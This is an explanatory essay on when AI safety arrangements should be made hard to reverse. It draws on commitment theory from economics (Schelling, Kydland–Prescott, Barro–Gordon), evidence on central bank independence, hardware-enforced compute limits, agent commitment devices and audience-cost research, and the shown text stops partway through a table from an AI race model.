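# Binding commitments and flexibility in AI governance: when to make safety arrangements hard to reverse

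## What it means to bind a future decision

A commitment is a present act that changes what a later decision-maker can do or will want to do. A statement of intent changes neither. Economists, lawyers and students of international relations have studied commitments for decades, partly because of the odd fact that a person, a company or a state can benefit from giving up options. This can happen when other people act on their guess about which option the decision-maker will take, or when the person who chooses later wants something different from the person who is planning now. An extra option does no harm to someone who decides alone and whose wishes stay the same, since they can leave it unused.

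Both conditions are common in AI governance. A safety arrangement is largely a promise about future conduct, and the people who make it may have left, or may face much heavier commercial pressure, by the time it becomes hard to keep. The promise protects nobody very much if they or their successors can drop it without consequence, but if nobody can drop it, an early mistake may stay in force for years. The people who design a safety arrangement therefore have to decide when to make it hard to reverse and when to leave it open to revision.

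Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, publish safety policies that set out the risks they test for and what they will do when a model crosses a threshold. These developers' owners, who may include a nonprofit or a trust as well as ordinary shareholders, have a say in who runs the company later. Legislatures can turn a promise into law, though a later legislature can usually repeal it. States can make promises to one another by treaty, and most treaties allow them to withdraw.

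### How giving up options can pay

The classic account comes from the American economist Thomas Schelling. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalled that the idea came to him in graduate school while he was reading reviews of a famous book on game theory rather than the book itself. He worked it out in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), which became the second chapter of his book *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960).

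His main example is a house. It is worth $20,000 to the buyer, and the seller knows this. The buyer announces that he will pay no more than $16,000. The seller has no reason to believe him, because at $17,000 or $19,000 the buyer would still rather have the house than not. Now suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party: if he pays more than $16,000, he forfeits $5,000. Any higher price now costs him more than $21,000 in all, for a house worth $20,000 to him, so he would walk away. The seller can take $16,000 or keep the house. The buyer has improved his position by making one of his own choices expensive. (A forfeit of $4,000 would already have been enough.)

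Schelling pointed out how this can go wrong. If the seller does not know about the bet, or does not understand it, the buyer has made a "needless surrender of flexibility". If the seller can find the third party, he can offer him a small sum to release the buyer and threaten to sell at $16,000 otherwise, which would leave the third party with nothing. And if the seller has also bound himself to accept no less than $19,000, there is no sale, although both men wanted one. Schelling also thought it remarkable that people and nations have no simple, universal way of committing themselves. Most methods are ambiguous or work only occasionally.

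The house buyer gains at the seller's expense. Safety arrangements mostly aim for binding that makes both sides better off, but they depend on the same mechanism and can fail for the same reasons.

### Credibility, entrenchment, discretion

A commitment is credible when others have good reason to expect that the party who made it will keep it even when doing so is against its interests. According to *Time Consistency*, a Money and Banking primer on monetary policy, a promise lacks credibility unless some institution or practice makes future policymakers worse off if they go back on it. Credibility also depends partly on what other people know, so a company that has thoroughly bound itself may still fail to convince anyone because outsiders cannot verify that it has.

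Entrenchment means deliberately making a rule or a body harder to change than an ordinary decision. Discretion, the source of flexibility, means leaving the later decision-maker free to choose in light of the circumstances. For anyone drafting a charter or a statute, commitment matters in the economists' sense of a decision to bind oneself. Sociologists, according to Fontaine's *Behavioral Consistency in Economics and Sociology*, have tended to see commitment as something that social forces do to a person after he has made a decision.

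No arrangement is simply reversible or irreversible. The table runs roughly from the loosest to the tightest.

| Arrangement | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| A blog post that states an intention | Someone edits the post, or ignores it |
| A published policy with an organisation's reputation behind it | A public retreat and some loss of trust |
| A contract | Payment of damages, or the other party's consent |
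| A statute | A new vote in the legislature |
| A constitutional rule | Often a supermajority, meaning a required share of votes above one half |
| A destroyed asset | Rebuilding it, if anyone can |

For the last row, Schelling imagined two countries that want to agree not to use an island militarily. If neither can make a convincing promise, they may have to destroy the island's usefulness. The American think tank Brookings (2016) ranks public policy commitments in a similar way, with institutions such as central banks as the strongest, clear goals or targets next, and formal public advice as the loosest. It also warns against over-commitment, which means tying policy too tightly to a particular goal.

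The order is only approximate. A reputation can be more binding than a contract if the contract has a single counterparty who is happy to renegotiate. Reversing a commitment can also be difficult in several ways, including the money it takes, the delay, the embarrassment and the number of people who must agree, and a designer can increase one of these without increasing the others. For example, a rule that anyone may change after a year's public notice is easy to reverse, but doing so takes at least a year.

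The working paper *Dynamic commitment and imperfect policy rules* stresses that a government that does not commit today can still do so later. In its model, this option to wait favours whichever regime is already in place, rules or discretion, and favours it more when uncertainty is greater. In AI, uncertainty is large and discretion is mostly the starting point, so the result is an argument for delaying commitment. The argument's weakness is that the people who would be willing to bind themselves today may not be in charge later.

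### Commitments, threats and promises

*The Strategy of Conflict* distinguishes plain commitments, threats and warnings, which people confuse in ordinary speech. With a plain commitment, a party fixes its own course of action, whatever the other side does. The house buyer does this, and in effect gets to move first. With a threat, a party commits to answering a certain act by the other side with something it would prefer not to do when the moment comes. If it would be glad to do it anyway, Schelling suggests the word "warning". A householder who says he will call the police on a trespasser is giving a warning, since he would have every reason to call them. If he says he will shoot, he is making a threat, and the trespasser may well doubt it.

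Schelling prefers to define a promise as a commitment that the other party controls and can enforce or release. His example is a corporation's legal "right" to be sued. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or find anyone willing to sign a contract with it, because nobody could hold it to its word.

Unlike a threat, a promise still has to be carried out when it works. For a safety promise, that can mean paying for tests and accepting delays year after year, and the temptation to stop returns each time.

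Threats and promises often depend on each other. Schelling observes that the threat of relentless pursuit will not by itself make spies come forward; the authorities must also promise immunity to those who do. Similarly, a regulator's threat to punish careless developers gives them little reason to be careful if they expect punishment either way.

Schelling argues that a threat is most credible when the party making it leaves itself as little room for judgment as possible, because the other side can see any loophole and will discount the threat. The trigger should be an overt act that outsiders can check, even if that makes it somewhat arbitrary. Promises also need conditions that can be checked. An employer who wants effort from a salesman cannot observe it, so he pays a commission on sales. A safety rule based on something measurable may likewise control what is measured but miss the danger,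 and then making the rule hard to reverse makes matters worse. The Mercatus Center's *Institutional Transition and the Problem of Credible Commitment*, which concerns countries moving towards democracy and markets, claims that what a reformer commits to matters even more than whether he can commit.

### A game of trust

A simple game shows how a party can gain from a rule that only takes something away from it. A government must either restrict an AI developer, say by forbidding it to deploy a certain kind of system, or trust its promise to test the system properly first. If the government trusts it, the developer then either keeps its promise or skimps on testing.

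| Government | Developer | Payoffs (government, developer) |
|---|---|---|
| Restricts | Has no choice to make | (1, 1) |
| Trusts | Honours its promise | (3, 3) |
| Trusts | Cuts corners | (0, 4) |

Game theorists solve such a game by working backwards from the last move. Once the government has trusted it, the developer gets 3 for honouring the promise and 4 for cutting corners, so it cuts corners. The government anticipates this and expects 0 from trusting and 1 from restricting, so it restricts, and the game ends at (1, 1). Both sides would have preferred (3, 3), but a promise doesn't change the developer's payoffs, even if the developer means it. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, argues that if a promise is valuable only for its influence on the other side, there is no general reason to expect anyone to fulfil it once the other side has acted.

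Now suppose the developer must pay a penalty, *f*, if it cuts corners. Its payoff from doing so falls to 4 − *f*, which is less than 3 whenever *f* is greater than 1. With a penalty of 1.5, for instance, cutting corners yields 2.5 and keeping the promise yields 3. The developer will now keep its promise, and the government, which can work this out, chooses to trust it. The outcome moves to (3, 3), so the developer's payoff rises from 1 to 3, and it never pays the penalty.

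A penalty of 0.5 has no effect, because cutting corners still yields 3.5 and the government still restricts. Schelling makes the same point with a game in which a self-imposed penalty must exceed 2 to have any effect. A smaller one is just a loss, so a sensible player would not take it on.

The threshold of 1 assumes that the government detects every breach. If it detects only one in four, a developer that maximizes its average payoff will cut corners unless the penalty is above 4. If the government puts the chance that the developer is honest at *p*, trusting is worth 3*p* on average. That is more than the 1 it gets from restriction when *p* is above one third, so even an imperfect commitment can be credible enough to change what others do.

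It also matters who can waive the penalty. If the payoffs are sums of money, then once the government has trusted the developer, the developer would pay up to 1 to escape the penalty, the difference between 4 and 3. An outsider who holds the claim to the penalty, and who expects to collect nothing from a well-behaved developer, has good reason to accept. The government has no reason to accept, because it would lose 3. As in the house buyer's problem with the third party, this supports leaving the power of release with whoever would bear the harm. But it does not settle who will do the punishing. As Myerson points out, relying on the state to enforce contracts only raises the question of what commits the state's officials to their roles. The answer differs depending on whether the commitment rests on reputation, money, law or physical locks.

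The game that predicts (1, 1) has a standard structure. Kreps (1990), in *Corporate Culture and Economic Theory*, used a one-sided dilemma of this sort for dealings between a buyer and a seller, and Harvard Magazine's *Games of Trust and Betrayal* describes a similar game that Bohnet and Zeckhauser ran with about a thousand people. The prediction assumes that players calculate their gains and losses. *Trust Versus Rationality*, a survey of the psychology, reports that people treat the decision to trust more as a matter of morality, etiquette and social obligation than of gain and loss. That claim is about individuals, and a company with changing managers and impatient investors is probably closer to the calculating player. The payoff numbers are an illustration, not a forecast.

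### Restraining successors and reassuring others

In the trust game the developer binds itself so that someone else will behave differently. People also bind themselves without trying to influence anyone else. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, a lecture on self-control, Schelling discusses acts such as smoking, procrastinating or panicking, where a person's preferences at the moment of action differ from their earlier ones. *The Strategy of Conflict* has milder cases, including a dieter who bets that he will keep to his diet and a smoker who goes on holiday deep in the wilds without cigarettes. Organisations have this problem in a stronger form, because a different person may make the later decision. Economists call the problem time inconsistency, meaning that a plan that is best today will no longer look best to the decision-maker when the time comes to carry it out.

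A commitment meant to restrain one's successors needs a different design from one meant to reassure others. Others must know about a commitment to be reassured by it, whereas restraint can work without publicity, as the smoker's plan does. Reassurance can bring benefits as soon as the other side changes its behaviour, while restraint helps only when a successor is tempted to do what the commitment prevents. The two purposes also affect who should have the power to release the commitment. A developer that wants to reassure a government can give the government that power, and the two can then agree to drop a rule that has turned out badly. A founder who wants to restrain later managers cannot give it to them, and may struggle to find anyone else who should have it.

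A rule meant to restrain a successor is also harder to justify later than one meant to reassure another party. A successor who wants to abandon the rule may have been tempted, or may have learned something that the people who wrote it did not know, and even the successor may find it hard to tell which. A rule meant to reassure is easier to test, by asking whether the other party still wants it.

Many safety arrangements have to both restrain future decision-makers and reassure outsiders, and it is easy to do only one. If a board quietly adopts a rule that later directors cannot change, the rule restrains them, but a government or rival that does not know the rule is permanent has no reason to relax. If a chief executive makes a well-publicised pledge that the next chief executive can withdraw, outsiders may feel reassured for a time, but the pledge does not restrain the successor.

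## Why good plans are abandoned later

A plan can be abandoned even if the person who made it stays in charge, wants the same things as before and has learned nothing new. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) gave the standard demonstration of this. Milton Friedman had already argued that economic policy should follow rules because governments know too little about when and how strongly their measures will take effect. Kydland and Prescott assumed a government that knows all this and shares one fixed goal with the public. Even so, it does worse by making the best available decision at each moment than by following a rule.

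### Floods, patents and oil

Their first example is a flood plain. Suppose it would be best if nobody built houses there, but once people have built, it is best to protect them with expensive dams and levees. The government can announce that it will never pay for flood defences, and people who believed this would live elsewhere. But people expect the government to protect families once they live on the plain, so they build anyway, and army engineers then build the levees. The government's concern for the residents defeats its plan. A law against building on the plain would have avoided the expense.

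Governments rarely cancel patents, even though the public does best if anyone may copy a product once it has been invented. A government that cancelled them for this reason would soon have few new inventions, and hardly anyone proposes it. Economists instead ask how long a patent should last, weighing the incentive to invent against the higher prices that buyers pay. Kydland and Prescott wanted economists to think about inflation and taxes in the same way. They also suspected that oil companies were holding back investment because they expected price controls. A tax on "excessive" oil profits could affect future investment, although its supporters were right that it could not affect investments the companies had already made.

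As in the trust game, the other side acts first. People act on what they expect the government to decide, and by the time the government decides, its decision can no longer influence what they did. The decision will match the original plan only if people's expectations did not affect their behaviour, or if their behaviour did not affect the goal. People need only a rough idea of how the government tends to respond for this problem to arise.

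Constant revision can also do damage. In one of Kydland and Prescott's simulations, officials kept readjusting an investment tax credit, each time treating firms' behaviour as fixed, but firms adapted to every change. The economy improved for two rounds, then deteriorated, and ended up clearly worse off than if the officials had left the credit alone.

### The Barro–Gordon model

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, put the inflation version of the problem into a few lines of algebra. In each period a policymaker chooses the inflation rate that minimises this cost:

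cost = (*a*/2)π² − *b*(π − πᵉ)

π is actual inflation, and πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they made their decisions. The number *a* measures how much inflation hurts, and squaring π makes each extra point hurt more than the last. The number *b* measures the benefit of a point of *surprise* inflation, which can temporarily reduce unemployment and also shrinks the real value of government debt. Barro and Gordon estimated that in 1981, with about $1 trillion of American public debt outstanding, one point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government. The costs in the model are those of a representative citizen, so the policymaker is not selfish.

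Once people have formed their expectations, the policymaker takes πᵉ as given. At the margin, raising inflation adds *a*π to the cost and subtracts *b*, so the policymaker raises inflation until the two are equal, at π = *b*/*a*. But people can do this calculation too, so they expect *b*/*a*. Inflation then matches their expectations, so the second term is zero and only the harm from inflation remains, (*a*/2)(*b*/*a*)², or *b*²/(2*a*). If the policymaker could bind itself to zero inflation and people knew it, the cost would be zero.

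With *a* = 2 and *b* = 6, the policymaker chooses 3% inflation, and the possible outcomes are as follows.

| People expect | Policymaker chooses | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0 |
| 0% | 3% | −9 (a gain) |
| 3% | 3% | 9 |
| 3% | 0% | 18 |

Whatever inflation people expect, the loss is 9 lower at 3% inflation than at zero. A policymaker who is free to choose therefore always picks 3%, people come to expect it, and the loss is 9 in every period. Announcing a zero-inflation policy changes nothing, and carrying it out while people still expect 3% would produce the largest loss.

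Barro and Gordon also asked whether fear of losing credibility could keep a policymaker to its promises without a binding rule. They supposed that after a broken promise people expect 3% inflation for one period and then trust the policymaker again. Breaking a promise of zero inflation gains 9 now and loses 9 next period. Since the policymaker gives future losses less weight than present ones, cheating is worthwhile, and people will not believe the promise. They can believe a promise of low but positive inflation. If the policymaker counts next period's losses at a share *q* of their full value, the lowest inflation it can credibly promise is (*b*/*a*)(1 − *q*)/(1 + *q*). That is about 0.16% when *q* is 0.9, but it rises to 1% for a policymaker who cares less about the future and has a *q* of one half. The exact figures depend on how long people stay distrustful, and Barro and Gordon admitted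 that they had no satisfactory way to settle that.

### Four reasons for departing from a plan

In this model, the policymaker abandons the plan because other people have already relied on it. Other possible reasons for abandoning a plan are a change in who is in charge, a shift in power or competition, and new information. All four cases look like broken promises from outside, but not all of them justify making the promise harder to break.

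A binding commitment can help even the people it restrains when others rely on it. Kydland and Prescott imagined a majority of workers adopting a constitution that stops them from seizing capitalists' wealth. Savers then save more, firms have more capital, and wages rise. Kydland and Prescott also suggested that Congress could pass monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. Congress could still change any rule, but people would have time to adjust first.

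A binding commitment protects the founders' aims after other people take charge, and whether that is good depends on whose aims are better. Founders who care about safety have a fairly strong reason to bind their successors if they expect investors to install someone who cares less, but a much weaker one if they only have a general distrust of the next generation.

Pressure can also lead the people who made a plan to abandon it, even if their aims haven't changed. For example, a rival may catch up, or an investor the company depends on may demand faster releases. If the planners foresaw such pressure and wanted the plan to survive it, making the plan binding does what they intended. It may also reduce the pressure, since an investor gains little by pushing managers to drop a rule they have no power to drop. But if the rule binds only one competitor, it may help the least careful competitor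 take the lead.

New information is the main argument for discretion, because the planners themselves would have chosen a different plan if they had known it. Barro and Gordon covered part of this case by letting *b*, the benefit of surprise inflation, vary. It might be higher in a war than in a quiet year, and the policymaker sees its value after people have formed their expectations. Suppose *b* is equally likely to be 2 or 10, so its average is still 6. The ideal rule sets inflation at *b* minus its average, divided by *a*, which gives 2% when *b* is 10 and −2% when *b* is 2. People still expect zero on average. The average cost is −4, compared with 0 for a fixed rule of zero inflation and 5 for full discretion. If the standard deviation of *b* exceeded its average, discretion would also beat the fixed rule.

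Under the ideal rule, the policymaker has to accept unexpectedly low inflation in quiet times, and perhaps a recession, in return for freedom to act in emergencies. Whoever writes the rule must also know in advance which circumstances will matter. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* distinguishes rules that prescribe the same action in all circumstances from rules that prescribe a different response for each. Neither kind helps with a development nobody foresaw. Someone then has to use judgment, and a person with the power to do that can also use it when nothing unforeseen has happened.

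### A developer at its threshold

Imagine a developer that promises to stop training more capable models if one of its systems can carry out a serious cyberattack without human help, and to resume only when it has adequate safeguards. Partly because of this promise, a government shelves a licensing law and several safety researchers join the company. Three years later a model reaches the threshold. A rival is perhaps two months behind, and the chief executive who made the promise has left. The company's own evaluators have also come to think that the test exaggerates the danger, because the simulated networks in it were easier to break into than real ones. The company carries on training. (This developer is invented, although real ones have rewritten their safety policies.)

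All four reasons apply here. The government and the researchers have already acted, so the company has received much of the benefit of its promise. It has new management, and because of the rival it would now lose more by stopping. The evaluators may also be right. In public the company will probably emphasise their finding, because the people who wrote the promise would be most likely to accept that reason, and its managers may sincerely believe it.

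Outsiders learn little when a developer says its threshold was wrong. Suppose that 30 out of 100 developers in this position have really discovered that the threshold was wrong, and all 30 say so. If 63 of the other 70 say the same, only 30 of the 93 claims are true, or about 32%. Outsiders would have assumed 30% without hearing any claim. These numbers are made up, but the problem arises whenever a false explanation is about as easy to give as a true one.

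Evidence for relaxing a rule deserves more weight if the company published it a year before the rival caught up than if it turns up in the same month. It also helps if someone with no stake in the next release has checked it. A developer that really follows the evidence should sometimes tighten its rules too, much as Barro and Gordon's ideal policymaker sometimes accepts painfully low inflation. Outsiders have reason to be suspicious if every discovery permits faster work.

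Even these signs may fail, because a rival's progress both adds pressure to abandon the promise and provides new information about whether keeping it would help. If the rival is going to build the dangerous system anyway, stopping may prevent less harm than the drafters assumed. But they may have written the promise precisely for a close race, when the temptation to continue would be greatest. If the text does not cover a close rival, those who want to stop and those who want to continue can both claim to be following its spirit. The drafters could have avoided some of this argument by stating whether the promise still holds when a competitor is near.

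### Handing the decision to someone else

A government that cannot trust its own later judgment can give the decision to someone with different priorities. *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target* (Rogoff, 1985) showed that a society can benefit from a central banker who cares more about inflation, relative to employment, than the society does. If the banker's *a* is twice the public's, the Barro–Gordon formula gives inflation of *b*/(2*a*) instead of *b*/*a*. In the example above, inflation falls from 3% to 1.5% and the public's loss falls from 9 to 2.25.

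Rogoff's ideal banker puts a large but finite weight on inflation, even though the reasoning above, taken alone, favors the strictest banker the public can find. His reason is that economies suffer supply shocks, such as a sudden rise in the price of oil, and a banker who looks only at inflation will let employment swing too widely in response.

*Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes instead a banker who shares the public's priorities but has an official target below the inflation rate the public wants. With the numbers above, a banker who would overshoot any target by three points gets a target of −3% and ends up at zero. Under the paper's simpler assumptions, this removes the excess inflation without the extra swings in output that Rogoff's banker would cause. The economist Bennett McCallum objected that delegation only moves the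 problem, because both designs rely on the government to leave the banker alone.

### The evidence from central banks

Inflation in 18 industrial countries averaged 9.7% a year in the 1970s. It averaged 4.9% in Germany and 12.6% in the United Kingdom, although both went through the same oil shocks. Economists suspected that the legal position of central banks explained part of the difference. *Central Bank Independence and Economic Performance*, a 2007 review by the Congressional Research Service, describes how economists scored the laws governing these banks. One early index graded 12 central banks from 1 to 4 on who controls their budgets and who has the final say over policy. Another was based on eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether the head of the bank serves for more than five years.

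The best-known result comes from Alesina and Summers (1993), who compared 16 OECD countries in *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*. The inflation figures cover 1955 to 1988, according to Macmillan's textbook chart of their data, *Inflation and Central-Bank Independence*. Countries whose politicians controlled the central bank tended to have higher and more variable inflation, but Alesina and Summers found little evidence that political control affected growth, unemployment or real interest rates. Independence therefore seemed to have almost no downside. The harm to employment that Rogoff had predicted did not show up, though 16 countries are a small sample in which to look for it.

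Some kinds of independence seem to matter more than others. According to the Congressional Research Service, the results depend mainly on whether the law allows a central bank to refuse to finance the government's deficit. Legal protection of the bank's board from politicians had a negligible effect. If that carries over to AI, the designers of a safety body should pay at least as much attention to what it can refuse to do as to who appoints its members.

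The correlation does not show that independence caused the low inflation. Posen (1995), in *Declarations Are Not Enough*, complained that the discussion treated countries' earlier choices of monetary regime as if they were random. A country where powerful groups hate inflation may both set up an independent bank and punish politicians who let prices rise, so its low inflation may be wrongly credited to the bank. Campillo and Miron (1996), in *Why Does Inflation Differ Across Countries?*, controlled for more possible causes and found that independence was relatively unimportant, while openness to trade and the government's need for revenue mattered more. They also found that openness and political stability affected inflation in the direction that the theory of time inconsistency predicts. Their results therefore weaken the case for a central-bank statute as the remedy more than they weaken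 the theory.

Cargill (1995), in *The statistical association between central bank independence and inflation*, pointed out that the Bank of Japan, which depended on other government institutions, had controlled inflation better than the more independent Federal Reserve. His comparison depends on which years are chosen. In Congressional Research Service figures, Japan had lower inflation than the United States in the 1980s and 1990s but higher inflation in each of the three decades before.

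Other economists have argued that the effect is large. Carlstrom and Fuerst (2006), in *Central Bank Independence and Inflation*, calculated that greater independence could account for nearly two thirds of the improvement in industrial countries' inflation over two decades. Average inflation in these countries fell from 5.6% in 1955–88 to 2.7% in 1988–2000, according to their companion article, *Central Bank Independence* (2006). Both pieces were published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, which, as part of a central bank, has an obvious interest in the conclusion. The St. Louis Fed's *Central Bank Independence and Inflation* also names independence as a key reason for the decline in inflation, alongside faster productivity growth and globalisation. Since these changes happened over roughly the same years, it is hard to say how much each contributed.

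The newest cross-country study is less favourable to central-bank independence. According to the abstract in *What matters for central banks?* (2025), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, it covers 37 advanced economies during the Great Moderation, the calm decades before the 2008 financial crisis. Countries with better institutions overall had better inflation and growth records, but neither central-bank independence nor inflation targets made a significant difference. When inflation returned in 2022, the main influences on it were a country's reliance on imports from Russia and how that reliance interacted with growth after the pandemic. Independence may have shown no significant effect partly because rich countries had been making their central banks more independent, so there may have been few dependent ones left to compare.

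The benefits of central bank independence may also depend on good institutions. *What is Central Bank Independence?*, from the free-market research institute AIER, summarises a 2017 article by Daniyar Nurbayev, who found that independence had no significant effect on price stability where the rule of law was weak. A government that ignores its courts can also ignore the statute that makes the central bank independent.

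## What makes a promise hold

In the trust game, a large enough penalty made the developer's promise worth believing, but the game didn't include a source for that penalty. In practice, people can make a promise hold by removing the option of breaking it, penalizing a breach, handing the decision to someone with different interests, or requiring other people's consent, and most arrangements combine these methods.

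### Removing the option

Nobody needs to watch or punish a party that can no longer break its promise. Schelling's two countries achieve this by destroying their island's military usefulness, after which it doesn't matter who governs them. Removing the option works only if it is really gone, no substitute is available, and the other side can see this. A developer that deletes a dangerous model has given up little if an employee kept a copy, or if the company can train the model again in three months. Permanent removal also means the party can't use the option later, even for a good reason.

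Removing an option for a limited time sacrifices less than removing it permanently. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this with the chips used to train and run AI models. Each chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor, and everything entering or leaving the chip would pass through that processor. The processor would hold a secret cryptographic key and use it to sign statements about the chip's work, such as that a certain model took less than a stated amount of computation to train. Trying to open the enclosure would erase the key and could also burn out the chip. Since rival governments would have to trust the device, anyone would be able to inspect its design.

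The processor could also enforce rules, such as a limit on the computation used for any one model. Petrie and colleagues use the term "binding commitment" for an arrangement in which the owner of the chips chooses a set of rules and a fixed period during which even the owner cannot remove them. The chips can prove to outsiders that the rules are in force. Other developers or governments can make the same commitment in return, and none of them has to submit to an outside rule-maker.

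The weak point is the end of the term, when everyone might be free at once. The parties could therefore promise to renew some time before the old commitment runs out. If the term ends in December and renewal is due in September, a party that has not renewed by October has given the others about three months' warning, while its own chips are still under the old rules. However, the promise to renew is an ordinary promise that the chips do not enforce.

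One side also has to commit first, because a commitment of the form "I will if you will" is difficult to build into a chip. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the parties take turns, each locking some of its chips in every round. If one side stops, the other has exposed only part of its stock.

The owner can still avoid the rules by using other chips. A state with its own chip factories could gradually leave the arrangement by making chips without the enclosure. A developer might also split a large system into several smaller networks that each stay under the limit, though this would probably make the system less capable. The processor can monitor a computation but cannot detect its purpose. For example, a search for security holes looks the same whether the user means to repair or exploit them. Many of the safety properties that governments would most like to enforce are still too vague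 for a chip to check.

Most of this is only a proposal. When Petrie and colleagues wrote in April 2025, some AI chips already offered "confidential computing", which encrypts data in use and allows a chip to prove how it is configured. This did not yet work for jobs spread over several AI chips, though the chipmaker Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would support them. Researchers had also used existing features to prototype a test in which the developer never sees the questions and the tester never sees the model. An enclosure that could withstand tampering by a determined state was still a research goal, and the industry had no standard for tamper protection on AI chips. Petrie and colleagues thought that reaching the necessary security could take several years. They were confident that some version is feasible, but doubted that early versions could restrict the content of later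 rule updates.

### Commitments between AI agents

Software can remove options too. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) lists systems that researchers could build around AI agents, which carry out tasks such as buying goods online. The list includes commitment devices, tools that enforce commitments between agents. Suppose one company's agent orders software from another's. A simple device would be a program that takes the payment at the start and releases it when the software arrives and passes an agreed test. Until then, the buyer's agent cannot take the money back and the seller's agent cannot collect it.

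Such a program can act only on what it holds and what it can check. It cannot seize money that nobody deposited, and if the order was for legal advice, it may be unable to check whether the advice is good. Both sides also have to use compatible systems. Chan and colleagues expect commitment devices to be most useful once agents can negotiate and carry out complex agreements, and they suggest that work on tools for more distant abilities could wait.

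When the program cannot settle a dispute, the injured party needs a person or company to pursue, because an AI agent is not a legal entity. An anonymous agent that breaks a commitment may also return under a new name. Chan and colleagues therefore propose ways to link agents to legal identities, which need not be public. They also propose tools for undoing an agent's mistakes, but these could weaken commitments, because a seller cannot rely on a payment that the buyer can reverse by calling it a mistake.

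### Putting a price on breach

A party that can still break its promise can make doing so expensive by leaving a deposit with an outsider, signing a contract that provides for damages, or accepting legal liability for any resulting harm. This works only if the promise is specific enough for a court or arbitrator to decide whether the party broke it, and if the party can pay.

A fixed penalty may become too small to deter a breach. Suppose a developer agrees to pay $50 million if it releases a model without an outside test. The penalty is enough while skipping the test would earn the company $20 million. If competition later raises the value of an early release to $500 million, the company can pay the penalty and still profit. A penalty tied to revenue adjusts better to such changes, but it still won't deter a company near bankruptcy with little left to lose. Legal liability has a similar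 limit, since no company can pay for a harm much larger than its assets.

Many public promises rest mainly on reputation, which needs no contract. Political scientists have studied its role most closely in leaders who threaten other countries with force. They use the term "audience cost" for the political damage a leader suffers at home for making a threat and then backing down. James Fearon argued in 1994 that audience costs give democracies an advantage in a crisis, because an opponent who knows that the leader would suffer for retreating will take the threat seriously.

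Audience costs are hard to observe. If leaders avoid threats that would bring large audience costs if abandoned, the largest costs never appear in the historical record. In *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, Tomz (2007) avoided this problem by running experiments within public opinion surveys. He asked people to judge a hypothetical leader and varied what the leader had done, comparing reactions to an empty threat with reactions to making no threat and staying out. He found audience costs under a wide range of conditions, and they grew as the leader escalated further before backing down. They remained high when he controlled for respondents' own policy views. Respondents who disapproved tended to mention the leader's inconsistency, lost credibility or general incompetence.

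Public disapproval of empty threats does not prove that threats are credible. In *The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining*, Trager and Vavreck (2011) pointed out that Tomz had not compared the approval a leader loses by backing down with the approval lost by going to war. Their two large survey experiments measured approval of a president after every possible outcome, including war. The comparison matters because a leader who would lose 10 points of approval by backing down and 15 by fighting still has a reason to back down. The 10-point loss makes his threat somewhat more believable, but it is not enough to bind him.

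### Do audiences really punish?

Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, looked for audience costs in real crises since 1945 and found hardly any. They chose cases that should have suited the theory, especially those with a clear ultimatum. In the clearest of these, the Suez crisis of 1956, a democratic leader backed down and the public did not punish him. They found no case in which a public that opposed using force punished a leader for failing to carry out a threat.

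Snyder and Borghard's explanation begins with leaders, who avoid tying themselves down because they value flexibility. Leaders warn of unspecified "grave consequences" and leave open when, where and how they will respond. If they retreat, they can say that the opponent's action was not the kind they had warned about, that a boycott counted as carrying out the threat, or that they will respond later. They can also say that circumstances have changed, as when the Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending fighter aircraft there. Another survey experiment they discuss, by Levendusky and Horowitz, found that audience costs shrink dramatically when a president can point to new information.

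Voters care more about whether a policy is good than about whether it matches what the leader said earlier. Some publics do punish leaders who back down from a threat, but these publics usually wanted a hard line before the leader made any threat, so it is hard to tell whether they are angry about the broken threat or about the policy. Snyder and Borghard also suspect that surveys exaggerate this punishment, because surveys draw people's attention to the broken threat in a way that news coverage may not.

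The two sets of findings are compatible. People seem to dislike inconsistency when someone points it out and little else is at stake, but a real crisis gives them much else to care about. Snyder and Borghard may have set a demanding test, since the leaders who most feared punishment would not have made the threats at all. But a commitment is not much use for AI safety if it holds only when nothing important competes with it.

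Much of the research on audience costs studied threats, whereas safety policies consist mostly of promises. People might react differently to a broken promise than to a leader backing down from a threat, although *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory* argues that a public which values consistency should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Chaudoin (2012) tested broken promises in a survey experiment on trade agreements. People who already supported or opposed free trade reacted little when told that their leader had broken an agreement. Only those with no opinion on trade changed their view of the leader's conduct.

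If Chaudoin's result carries over to AI, a developer that drops a safety promise will lose little support from people who want faster progress, or from people who already distrust it and so gave it little support to begin with. Any larger loss would have to come from customers, employees and officials who have not made up their minds, and they would have to hear about the breach. Most of the excuses Snyder and Borghard list would work just as well for a company that wanted to release a model early. A developer that wants its reputation to bind it should therefore write promises with few loopholes and arrange for someone else to announce when it has broken one.

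### Penalties in an AI race

Even if a penalty is large enough, someone has to decide who should face it. A regulator could punish every developer that takes risks, or only those that promised not to. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) compares these approaches in a model.

Two developers race for a prize of 10,000, which takes about 100 rounds of careful work to reach. Safety precautions cost a developer 1 per round. A developer that ignores them avoids this cost and works 1.5 times as fast. The first to finish takes the prize, and developers that finish together share it. A developer that wins by ignoring precautions may suffer a disaster and lose everything it gained. The figures below are each developer's average winnings per round, excluding the cost of precautions and the small earnings along the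 way.

| Chance of disaster | Both careful | Both careless | Careless against a careful rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50 | 60 | 120 |
| 60% | 50 | 30 | 60 |
| 90% | 50 | 7.5 | 15 |

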